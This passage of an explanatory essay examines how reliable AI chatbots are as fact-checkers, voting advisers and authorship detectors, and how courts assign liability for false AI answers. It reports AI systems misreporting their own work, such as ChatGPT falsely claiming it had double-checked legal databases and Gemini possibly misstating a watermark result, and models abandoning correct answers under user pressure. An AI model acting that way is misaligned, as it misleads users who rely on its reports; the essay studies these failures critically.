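| Posts on which Community Notes volunteers chose to write, among those people asked Grok about | 27.3% | 68% | 94% |
| Claims that professional fact-checkers chose | 8.0% | 33% | 98% |
| Invented example of rumours | 5.0% | 23% | 99% |

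A "false" verdict on a wild rumour is therefore almost certainly right, while a "true" verdict on the same rumour is probably wrong. The chance that a "true" verdict is wrong, which is p in the rule for when to check, is 0.15 when half the claims are true and 0.77 when 5 percent are. The tenant doesn't need to know the exact share. She can mostly trust a "true" verdict on a line from a housing charity's leaflet, but if she pastes in an anonymous post making a startling claim, she should look for the housing rule itself.

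A checker can be better at identifying false claims than true ones. Suppose a more cautious checker labels a claim true only when it finds solid confirmation, and so correctly labels just 60 percent of true claims but 98 percent of false ones. It would label 98 of the 2,000 rumours true, and 60 of those 98 (61 percent) would actually be true. It would also label 40 true claims false, which matters if one of them is a flood warning.

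To compare two such checkers, testers need results on true claims as well as false ones, but results on true claims are scarce. All 15 stories in NPR's test were false, so a chatbot that called every story false would have been right every time. Fact-checkers also write mostly about false claims, so a test based on their articles has the same weakness. The posts that people ask Grok to check would make a better sample if someone other than an AI model established which are true.

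A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 85 percent checker labels a rumour true, and a second checker, equally accurate but with independent errors, does the same. The chance that the rumour is true rises from 23 to 63 percent. If the second checker always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 23 percent.

### Asking the same system again

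The extreme case is *circular checking*, in which a user asks a system to confirm its own answer. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz asked whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT said it was. When he asked for its source, it said that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and it said they were real too. The cases went into a brief, the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

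ChatGPT couldn't search legal databases, so it had not double-checked anything. It generated the assurance the same way it had generated the cases, because "yes, it is real" is a likely reply to a question about a plausible citation. Schwartz had asked several questions, but all the answers came from ChatGPT. Searching a legal database for just one of the cases would have shown that the assurance was false.

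Today's models are less likely to invent a case and often search before answering, but the answers they give when challenged can still mislead. The UNESCO and UCL researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers on climate science, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Global Issues reports that every model gave in, and that users could push some into agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

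Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed, not eight in ten of all answers, did so at the first sign of disagreement. Since accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points in total, simple disagreement overturned about 25 to 28 answers in every 100. Heath writes that every model "gave up on providing correct answers", but they did not do so on every question, or accuracy would have fallen to almost nothing. Even so, the drop is large enough to make asking a chatbot whether it is sure a poor way to test its answer.

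Whether a model gave in to a user's pressure or insisted that a fake case was real, its second answer depended on the conversation and not on a new look at the facts, though the two faults look like opposites. Schwartz asked a question that invited reassurance, and the researchers made clear that they wanted a different answer. Under OpenAI's own rules, its models should not flatter users like this, but outside testers can evidently still get models to do it.

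When a chatbot changes its answer because a user disagrees, the original answer was probably right more often than wrong, though the user may feel that she has caught a mistake. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that a chatbot is right on 90 of 100 questions and that, when a user disagrees, it changes 30 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. It will then change 27 right answers and 6 wrong ones. About 82 percent of the answers it changes were right to begin with, even though it changes wrong answers at twice the rate.

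Asking again can help if it makes the system look at evidence. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" by going back over the sources and summarising them, and that the second response is usually better. This is one expert's experience, not a controlled test, but it fits the other evidence because his request can bring in pages the first answer missed and doesn't tell the chatbot which answer he hopes for. The tenant can do the same by asking which law sets the limit and opening the link.

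Checking an AI system's answer requires evidence from an independent source. When Full Fact asked about a supposed quarrel between Prince William and the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly denied it, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles of the kind that Full Fact often debunks. On X, a reader who doubts Grok may look for a Community Note, but AI systems have been writing some of these notes since September 2025. Indicator found that by January 2026 they accounted for about 18 percent of the notes that raters had found helpful. When a note agrees with Grok, it could therefore be the output of another AI system that drew on the same article.

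## Questions AI systems were not designed to settle

People ask chatbots some questions that no chatbot can settle, however good it is on facts that independent evidence can settle, such as whether a video shows Glasgow or Tel Aviv. Some of these questions require records or instruments the system lacks. Others have no agreed standard for a right answer, or are for a court, a school or a public office to decide. More training and better web search help little with any of them.

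### Missing records and instruments

In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce suspected his students had used ChatGPT for their coursework. Inside Higher Ed reported that he pasted their essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It replied that it had. He told the students they would all get an X for "incomplete", and that those he found guilty would get a zero. According to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023), he later reversed his position. The university announced that nobody had failed the class or missed graduation over the matter. It had cleared several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

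ChatGPT had no way to determine who wrote the essays. OpenAI may have stored a conversation in which a student asked for one, but the chatbot can't search other people's conversations, and its weights don't contain a log of what it has written. It generated a likely continuation of the prompt, as it does for any question. One student's confession doesn't show that the method works. If ChatGPT answers "yes" for every essay, it will be right about every student who cheated and wrong about all the others, so its answer can't be used to tell them apart.

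Users also ask chatbots whether a picture is AI-made. A model that examines only the picture has to judge by appearance, and Full Fact found that several models called AI-generated images real. According to a report in Dawn, fact-checkers in Uruguay showed Gemini an AI-generated image of a woman. Gemini said it was authentic and invented details about who she was and where the picture was taken.

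Google's detector can identify some AI images because Google's AI tools add an invisible watermark, called SynthID, to the images they generate or edit. Google tells the public to check a picture by uploading it to Gemini and asking whether it was made or edited with Google AI.

In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that the outlet's journalists asked Gemini to check the picture for SynthID, and published a story relying on its reply that the picture contained the markers. When they asked again, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph, didn't mention SynthID, and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. Less than an hour later it replied that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the image. Google said it couldn't reproduce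 the first answer, but it never explained the discrepancy.

Either the detector gave different results for the same file, or Gemini misreported the result or didn't run the detector. Gemini seems not to have run it for the second answer. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because they have no easy way to use the detector except through Gemini, which paraphrases the result within the rest of its answer. Google could fix this part of the problem by displaying the detector's output separately, where the language model can't alter it.

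Even an accurate report would answer a narrower question than the one most people are asking. A detected watermark is good evidence that Google's AI made or changed at least part of the picture. If the detector finds none, the picture may still come from another company's AI or from ordinary editing software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 suspicious pictures are fakes, that Google's tools made 30 of those, and that the detector finds 27 of the 30 with no false alarms. The other 173 pictures will show no watermark, but 73 of them will be fakes. A negative result would therefore lower the chance that a picture is fake only from 50 percent to 42 percent.

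The Intercept had better evidence available without any detector. Less than an hour before the White House post, the Homeland Security secretary had posted an image of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she had not been crying. The White House didn't dispute that its picture was doctored.

### No agreed standard

No tool could determine which party a voter should choose. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat as voting aids. The Euronews article *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with the results of two established online questionnaires, StemWijzer and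 Kieskompas.

The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56 percent of cases. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the far-right PVV got 30 percent of the recommendations and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA got 25 percent. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that their combined share was over 80 percent for one chatbot. Each of the 15 parties in parliament had the same number of profiles, so if the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, those two would have come first only about 13 percent of the time.

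The authority thought the skew followed from how chatbots work and was not deliberate, according to an agency report in The Jakarta Post (2025). Joost van der Burgt, the project manager, suggested that a model finds the user's end of the political spectrum and picks a party there that seems a safe choice. That explanation fits the two big parties better than it fits JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, which the chatbots also recommended surprisingly often. In March 2026, before the municipal elections, the authority also warned that chatbots ignore local parties, NL Times reported.

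A newer study from Germany is more favourable to the chatbots. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The survey had asked for their positions on tax and social spending, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash only these answers and asked which party each person should vote for. They then scored how well a party fits a voter:

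fit = −Σ w × |x − z|,

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists, w is the importance of the issue to the voter, and the sum runs over the three issues. A perfect match scores zero.

For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini chose was a better fit than the one they had voted for. For just over a third it was the same party, and for about 12 percent it was a worse fit. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because Gemini was given three issues and the score counted the same three. A voter who chose a party for its leader or its pension plans can therefore be scored as having made a poor choice. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that voters have many other reasons.

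Comparing Gemini with the formula is more informative because both used the voters' answers on the same three issues. They chose the same party for just under 70 percent of people. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the sample, compared with about 19 percent for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with about 5 percent. When the two chose different parties, Gemini's choice was mostly on the same side of politics as the formula's. Most of Gemini's extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP.

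The formula isn't a neutral standard either. Somebody had to choose the three issues and decide to count policies but not a party's competence. A voter can look up where a party stands on immigration, so a system can get the matching right or wrong, but only she can decide how much weight immigration should have. A questionnaire with a published method separates the matching from the weighting. A chatbot that only names a party gives her no way to see whether it used her weights or different ones.

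Experts can also struggle to agree on the merits of plans that nobody has carried out yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, they estimate, two researchers would agree on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only judgments made with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs of proposals that remained, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the resulting answer key 77 percent of the time.

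The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60 percent of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten points, so Fable may have been only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

An answer key like this records what experts prefer, not which proposals would have worked, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Models do much better when outcomes can be measured. In *TasteVal* (2026), which covers experiments with measurable results, the best model beat the expert baseline. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Researchers broadly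 agree on what makes a study well designed, but agree much less on which questions are worth asking.

### Decisions that belong to an institution

Some questions have a recognised method for answering them that does not include chatbots. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court in Atlanta, heard *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. A landscaper's insurer had refused to defend him in a lawsuit over an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and the parties disputed whether this was "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered that it was. The court decided the case on another ground. Newsom agreed with the result, but wrote separately to suggest that judges consider using chatbots as one of several aids for finding the ordinary meaning of words, because the models learn from how a great many people write.

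Newsom returned to the idea a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three chatbots about the phrase, ten times each. The replies varied in wording but were much the same in substance. This reassured him somewhat, since people's answers to the same question would vary too.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025), argue that a chatbot's reply reflects its developer's choices about data and training as well as ordinary usage, and that a judge can't separate the two influences. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) found that models' judgments on questions of interpretation depend heavily on how the question is phrased and which model answers it.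 Asking the same question ten times doesn't reveal the effect of phrasing, because the wording stays the same.

These are good reasons to give such answers little weight, but Newsom's use of them did little harm. ChatGPT's answers about trampolines did not decide who won or lost a case. Newsom also published his questions and the replies, and he gave his own reasons, which other judges and lawyers could challenge.

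ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer working for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer said that staff were reviewing the results and that he would never recommend simply doing what his program suggested. His caution was sensible, but it helps a supplier only if the reviewer can give a reason for cancelling the contract besides the model's having marked it.

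An opinion can be useful even when it binds nobody. Suppose a landlord keeps 150 of a tenant's deposit for a scratched floor. A chatbot might tell the tenant that such scratches usually count as normal wear, which may help her decide whether to dispute the deduction. But an adjudicator ruling on the dispute must hear the landlord, look at the photographs, give reasons that both parties can read, and accept that the loser may appeal. Using a chatbot to find a relevant rule doesn't interfere with this process, but adopting its verdict does, because there is nobody to question about that verdict.

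The two cases differ in how much they depended on the chatbot's answer. Without it, Newsom's opinion would still have its reasons, but the instructor's accusation would have rested only on suspicion. OpenAI's ban on using output for decisions that materially affect people is aimed at uses like the instructor's, though the company can't easily enforce it. The students were protected by an older arrangement, in which a named person had made the decision and a university could investigate it.

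### Who gives the role, and who can change the answers

Chatbots became election advisers because users asked and the systems answered, not because any election authority appointed them. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI announced that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly. Atkinson and Saproza quote the announcement but found that the models they tried would usually give a recommendation when pressed. The day before the midterm elections, NPR published McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which reported that chatbots were recommending candidates. NPR had pushed five chatbots to do so and got lists from four, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). For pictures, Google itself gave Gemini an advisory role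 by telling people to ask it.

Providers can change their AI systems' answers whenever they like, and sometimes a single employee can too. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorised modification" of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. People were already regularly asking Grok to rule on disputed claims, and one edit changed its replies to all of them. Dawn quotes Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, who was especially concerned that Grok had mishandled very sensitive subjects after being instructed to give "pre-authorised answers".

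People noticed this change at once because it was so crude. An instruction to trust one group of sources slightly less, on one subject, could have gone unnoticed for months. After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and tighten its review of changes to them. Publishing the prompts makes tampering with them easier to detect, but a company can shift a model's answers just as far through training, which leaves no instruction for outsiders to read. Asking the system doesn't help either. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed its prompt, it named xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as the "most likely" culprit, but it had no access to xAI's records, just as ChatGPT had no access to the students' conversations.

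People harmed by a wrong answer often have nowhere to complain. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, AI voting aids appeared online for towns such as Gouda and Leiden. They gave false information, and at least one recommended parties that weren't standing. Heerma, the interior minister, answered written questions about them from Bikker, a member of parliament (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). He said that no authority in the Netherlands had the power to act against unreliable or opaque AI voting aids, and advised parties that found mistakes to contact the provider themselves. One of the sites, keus.nl, which ran on Claude, went offline only because its founder took it down.

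The government is understandably reluctant to step in, because it wants to stay neutral in the debate around elections, and a ministry that corrected voting advice would be deciding how to describe its own opponents. Heerma was still looking into whether the state should take on a role. A local party that finds a mistake has a few weeks at most to get it corrected, and can't tell how many voters have already seen it. Mistakes by a general chatbot are even harder for the party to deal with, because it can read a public voting aid but can't see the private replies in which ChatGPT leaves it out.

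AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, estimates that one in ten people in the Netherlands, about 1.8 million, are likely to ask AI for voting advice. If they asked friends and relatives instead, some would get advice that leaned too far left and others too far right, and much of the error would cancel out. When many people rely on the same few chatbots, the errors add up. If a tenth of German voters had followed Gemini's recommendations instead of the formula's, the ten-point difference on the AfD would have moved about 1 percent of the national vote to the party.

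That is an upper estimate, because few people will vote for whatever party a chatbot names. But small shifts can matter. On the official count, the new party BSW fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5 percent it needed for seats in that election, and Gemini hardly ever recommended it. Courts could have a similar problem. A higher court can see and resolve the conflict when two judges misread a word in different ways, but judges who ask the same model may make the same mistake, leaving no conflict for the higher court to notice.

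### Refusing, redirecting or answering

Van der Burgt wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. When a system has no means of answering a question, users lose almost nothing if it refuses. If ChatGPT had replied that it keeps no record of what it writes for others, the instructor would have lost no useful information, and he might have asked the students for their drafts or talked to them about their essays.

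Refusing to give voting advice does more harm, mainly to people who have little other help. Established voting questionnaires mostly attract young, highly educated people with a strong interest in politics, who need them least. In the German study, the predicted gain from following Gemini was 43 percent larger for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Atkinson and Saproza argue that less educated and less interested voters may already have a chatbot on their phones and would never seek out a voting advice website. If the chatbot refuses to advise them, they may get their advice from a social media feed or vote for a name they recognise.

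This is the best argument for answering, though it is weaker than those percentages suggest. The researchers gave Gemini ready-made scores on three issues for twenty people at a time, and nobody in the study talked to it. A real user with little interest in politics may be unable to say what she thinks about taxes and social spending. The gain also doesn't make up for the tilt towards the AfD, since the same people would be following the skewed recommendations. But a ban that the system drops when the user insists, as seems to happen with the rules against recommending candidates, may be the worst arrangement, because users get the advice anyway and the provider has less reason to test advice that it officially doesn't give.

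Redirecting people to StemWijzer or its German equivalent, Wahl-O-Mat, avoids much of this, and their methods are public. But these questionnaires have 30 or more statements, and Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Euronews that people who don't understand some of them end up clicking at random. Redirecting also requires a competent body to redirect to. That may be a tribunal for a deposit dispute, and it is the election office for a polling place, but a town council election may have no tested voting aid.

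When an official source such as an election office has the answer, directing users to it is usually better than trying to reproduce it. Bot Mutiny describes a study of seven AI search tools and chatbots in which 13.9 percent of answers about voting procedures in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

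Chatbots can also set out the range of positions and leave the choice to the user. Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers built Wahl.Chat for the 2025 German election on this principle. It answers from the parties' manifestos, attributes each answer to the party rather than presenting it as fact, and tells the user when a party has no position. Someone still has to choose which positions to include. In a Dutch election with 27 parties, no readable answer can cover them all, and a chatbot that shortens the list is likely to drop the same small parties that the authority's test found missing. A range is also the wrong response to a factual question, such as the instructor's question about whether ChatGPT had written the essays.

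The last option is to answer and state the limits. Gemini's third reply about the White House picture did this well, whatever had gone wrong with the result, because it added that the tool couldn't determine whether other AI products had been used. But people may read the answer and skip the limit, as they do with the standing notice under the message box. A limit probably works better when it is part of the answer. A chatbot could ask a voter which issues matter to her, show where each party stands with links to the manifestos, and rank the parties by weights she can change, rather than name one party and add a warning. She would then have a search task with sources she can open. That takes longer than reading one name, and many people who ask a chatbot how to vote do so to save time.

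## Who is responsible when an AI answer is wrong

A wrong answer can harm the person who believes it, such as a tenant who gives up on her deposit too early. It can also harm the person or business it describes, such as an honest company that an AI system calls a fraud. Most court cases so far have come from this second group. They didn't ask the system anything or accept its terms, so a provider can't argue that they agreed to check its answers.

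### The Munich judgment

In January 2026, a Google search for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. This overview and a similar one six days later accused the publisher of subscription traps, of billing people after phone calls that never took place and of using several names to hide its activities, and advised readers on how to respond. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source cited in both overviews was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

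The two companies complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they filled in its online form. Eight days later, a search still returned much the same text. The companies applied to the Munich regional court (Landgericht München I) for an injunction, and on 28 May the court granted most of what they requested.

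According to the LG München I (2026) judgment, Google argued that it was only running a search engine. German courts hold a search engine operator responsible for other people's pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. Google said users could see from the links that the summary was based on other people's pages. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can check the links and know not to trust AI-generated information blindly.

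The judges thought the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the query in its own words, sorted the accusations under headings that none of the linked pages used, and gave advice. Most importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of those pages. Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

They then explained why the protection for search engines did not apply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had granted it because nobody could find anything on the internet without search engines, and because a search engine can't investigate what strangers write. But people can manage without an AI Overview, since the links are still there. Google can also compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. And if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would often have nobody to sue, because the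 websites had never made the false claims.

The judges answered the argument that users can check the overview by citing a rule from press law. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The judges added that if everyone had to open every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

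That last point is the strongest, because Google's two arguments conflict. Google defended the overview as a search aid that leaves the checking to the reader. But the overview answered "Yes" to a search for a company's name and "scam", which is in effect a question about whether the company is a fraud.

The court did hold Google liable for false answers, as news reports said, but only in an interim injunction. Google must stop repeating the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it doesn't have to compensate the publishers. German law lets people demand an end to an unlawful interference even if nobody was at fault, whereas damages normally require fault. The judges didn't decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained. They also refused two of the requests. One concerned a supposed partnership with a debt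 collector, which the judges didn't consider damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The other concerned a statement that neither overview contained.

The judgment was not yet final on 12 June, when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of technology policy, lists the injunction as in force. An appeal would go to the higher regional court in Munich and end there, because German procedure doesn't allow interim cases to reach the Federal Court of Justice.

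### A search result in a new format

On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume company wanted an injunction to stop Google using its trademarks in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-like search. When users asked for "scent twins" of the company's brands, these features named cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers.

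LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a trademark claim against Google over an AI Overview. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the judges found that Google had not. In their view, a reasonably attentive user recognises an AI Overview as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. They also found that Google doesn't need to distance itself from what the overview says.

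The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in its *KI Flash* (2026) that the two decisions need not conflict. The texts in the Berlin case largely kept to the content of the linked results, while those in the Munich case contained invented connections and advice. This difference explains the outcomes well enough. The legal tests also differ, because a company can make a statement of its own without using a trademark to sell anything.

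The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. LG Berlin II wrote that its view of the user would hold even if the AI system didn't expressly refer to its sources. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what other people had published. The Munich court, however, treated Google's control of the algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible. The Berlin finding is plausible if it means only that Google didn't favour its advertisers, since the perfume company hadn't shown that it did. As a general description it is wrong, because Google chooses the model, its instructions and how to rank pages.

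Other German courts have mostly favoured Munich's approach. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) lists a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle, and a Hamm decision based on unfair-competition law. The law is less settled than his description of these rulings as convergence suggests, since the Frankfurt court dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, and his list leaves out Berlin. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore soon decide when an AI system's words count as its provider's.

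### Warnings in American courts

The best-known US decision favoured the provider, partly because of its warnings. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. It accurately summarised passages he pasted in from the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

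In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI before trial, on three grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link, OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned of errors, and Riehl had a copy of the real complaint. He worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

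The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and Cason thought that holding OpenAI negligent merely for releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes would impose liability without fault. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The third ground was that he had suffered no loss.

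The ruling for OpenAI protects providers less than it seems to. The only reader was a journalist, Riehl, who had the original document and didn't believe the summary. A warning adds little in such a case, and it's unclear from the judgment whether the warning would have protected OpenAI if Riehl had believed the accusation and repeated it on air. Other courts also don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

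The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that he sued for $15 million in October 2025, and that Google replied that his complaints mostly concerned errors by its old chatbot Bard that it had addressed in 2023. According to Claims Journal (2026), Bard allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault and offered arguments in favour of his execution. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who saw or believed the statements and hadn't shown actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July in Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed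 him.

Actual malice will be hard to prove because no one at Google wrote the statements. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's "sensational" theory, in which the chatbot's answers allegedly incriminated Google. If the evidence is a chatbot's output about Google's intentions, it deserves as little weight as Grok's speculative answer about who had changed its instructions. Complaints that Google received and ignored would be much better evidence.

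A private business doesn't usually have to prove actual malice. The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of this. If it can prove that, it will have two things Walters lacked, readers who believed the false statement and a financial loss. Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta over its AI system was settled in August 2025 without a ruling.

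### The airline's chatbot

A firm that puts a chatbot on its own website has had even less success avoiding blame. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay.

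In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

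Air Canada also argued, as Google later did in Munich, that the correct information was one click away. The tribunal answered that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and binds only the parties, and the chatbot was probably an older and simpler system than ChatGPT. But of the claimants discussed here, only Moffatt lost money because he believed an answer. He could recover it because the answer came from the company that set the fares. If he had asked ChatGPT instead, Air Canada would have owed him nothing, and OpenAI's American terms disclaim any warranty of accuracy.

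### What readers are supposed to believe

Each of these decisions depends partly on what a reasonable reader makes of an AI answer.

| Decision | What a reasonable reader would think | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LG München I | The overview is a complete answer that gives no reason to check | Google must stop making most of the claims |
| LG Berlin II | The overview summarises search results, and Google isn't speaking for itself | The perfume company loses |
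| *Walters* | After those warnings, and with the real document at hand, the summary can't be taken as fact | OpenAI wins |
| *Moffatt* | One part of an airline's website is as accurate as another | The airline pays |

The reasonable reader is a legal standard, so studies can't prove a court wrong about how people ought to read, but they can test its assumptions about what people actually do. The Munich court's assumptions fit the evidence best. The Pew Research Center's browsing records and the experiment with the fictional system Theta both showed that people seldom open an answer's sources. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) also cites such studies in support of the court. These studies don't show that people believe what they don't check, but they weaken Google's argument that links protect readers from false summaries.

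Berlin is probably right that most people know an overview draws on web pages, but they don't necessarily discount it as a result. In interviews by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, people often took links as a sign of accuracy. Knowing where an overview comes from can therefore lead readers to trust it too much, since many overviews contain claims that their sources don't support.

The reader in *Walters* is the least typical. Riehl had the document in question and saw several warnings about it, including one that the system couldn't read it. Most people see only a general notice, which had almost no effect in the trial with medical students. If a court gave a general notice the same weight as the warnings Riehl received, it would assume an effect that the evidence doesn't support.

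### Claims about accuracy

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for small losses. Few tenants will sue over a deposit of 200, even if ten thousand of them lose that much to the same error. Regulators can act without waiting for a victim, and in the United States they have taken action against companies that advertised accuracy they couldn't demonstrate.

The clearest case is Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that independent tests on general text found the tool 53 percent accurate, and compared this to a coin toss. Workado had told customers that the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but it had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing. An FTC order finalised in August 2025 bars Workado from advertising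 the accuracy of such tools without competent and reliable evidence. The company also had to notify its customers, but it paid no fine.

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general's office said its investigation found the figure was likely inaccurate, while Pieces denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to back the claim.

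The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000 in an order finalised in early 2025. The Trump administration later told the FTC to review orders that might hold back innovation, and in December 2025 the agency set aside one against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. But the FTC finalised the Workado order after that instruction, so it still seems to be targeting unsupported accuracy claims.

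Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Delaware's Chancery Court declined to excuse false claims about an AI product as mere sales talk. A company that falsely presents its AI system as a working product to attract investment may be liable to investors for fraud.

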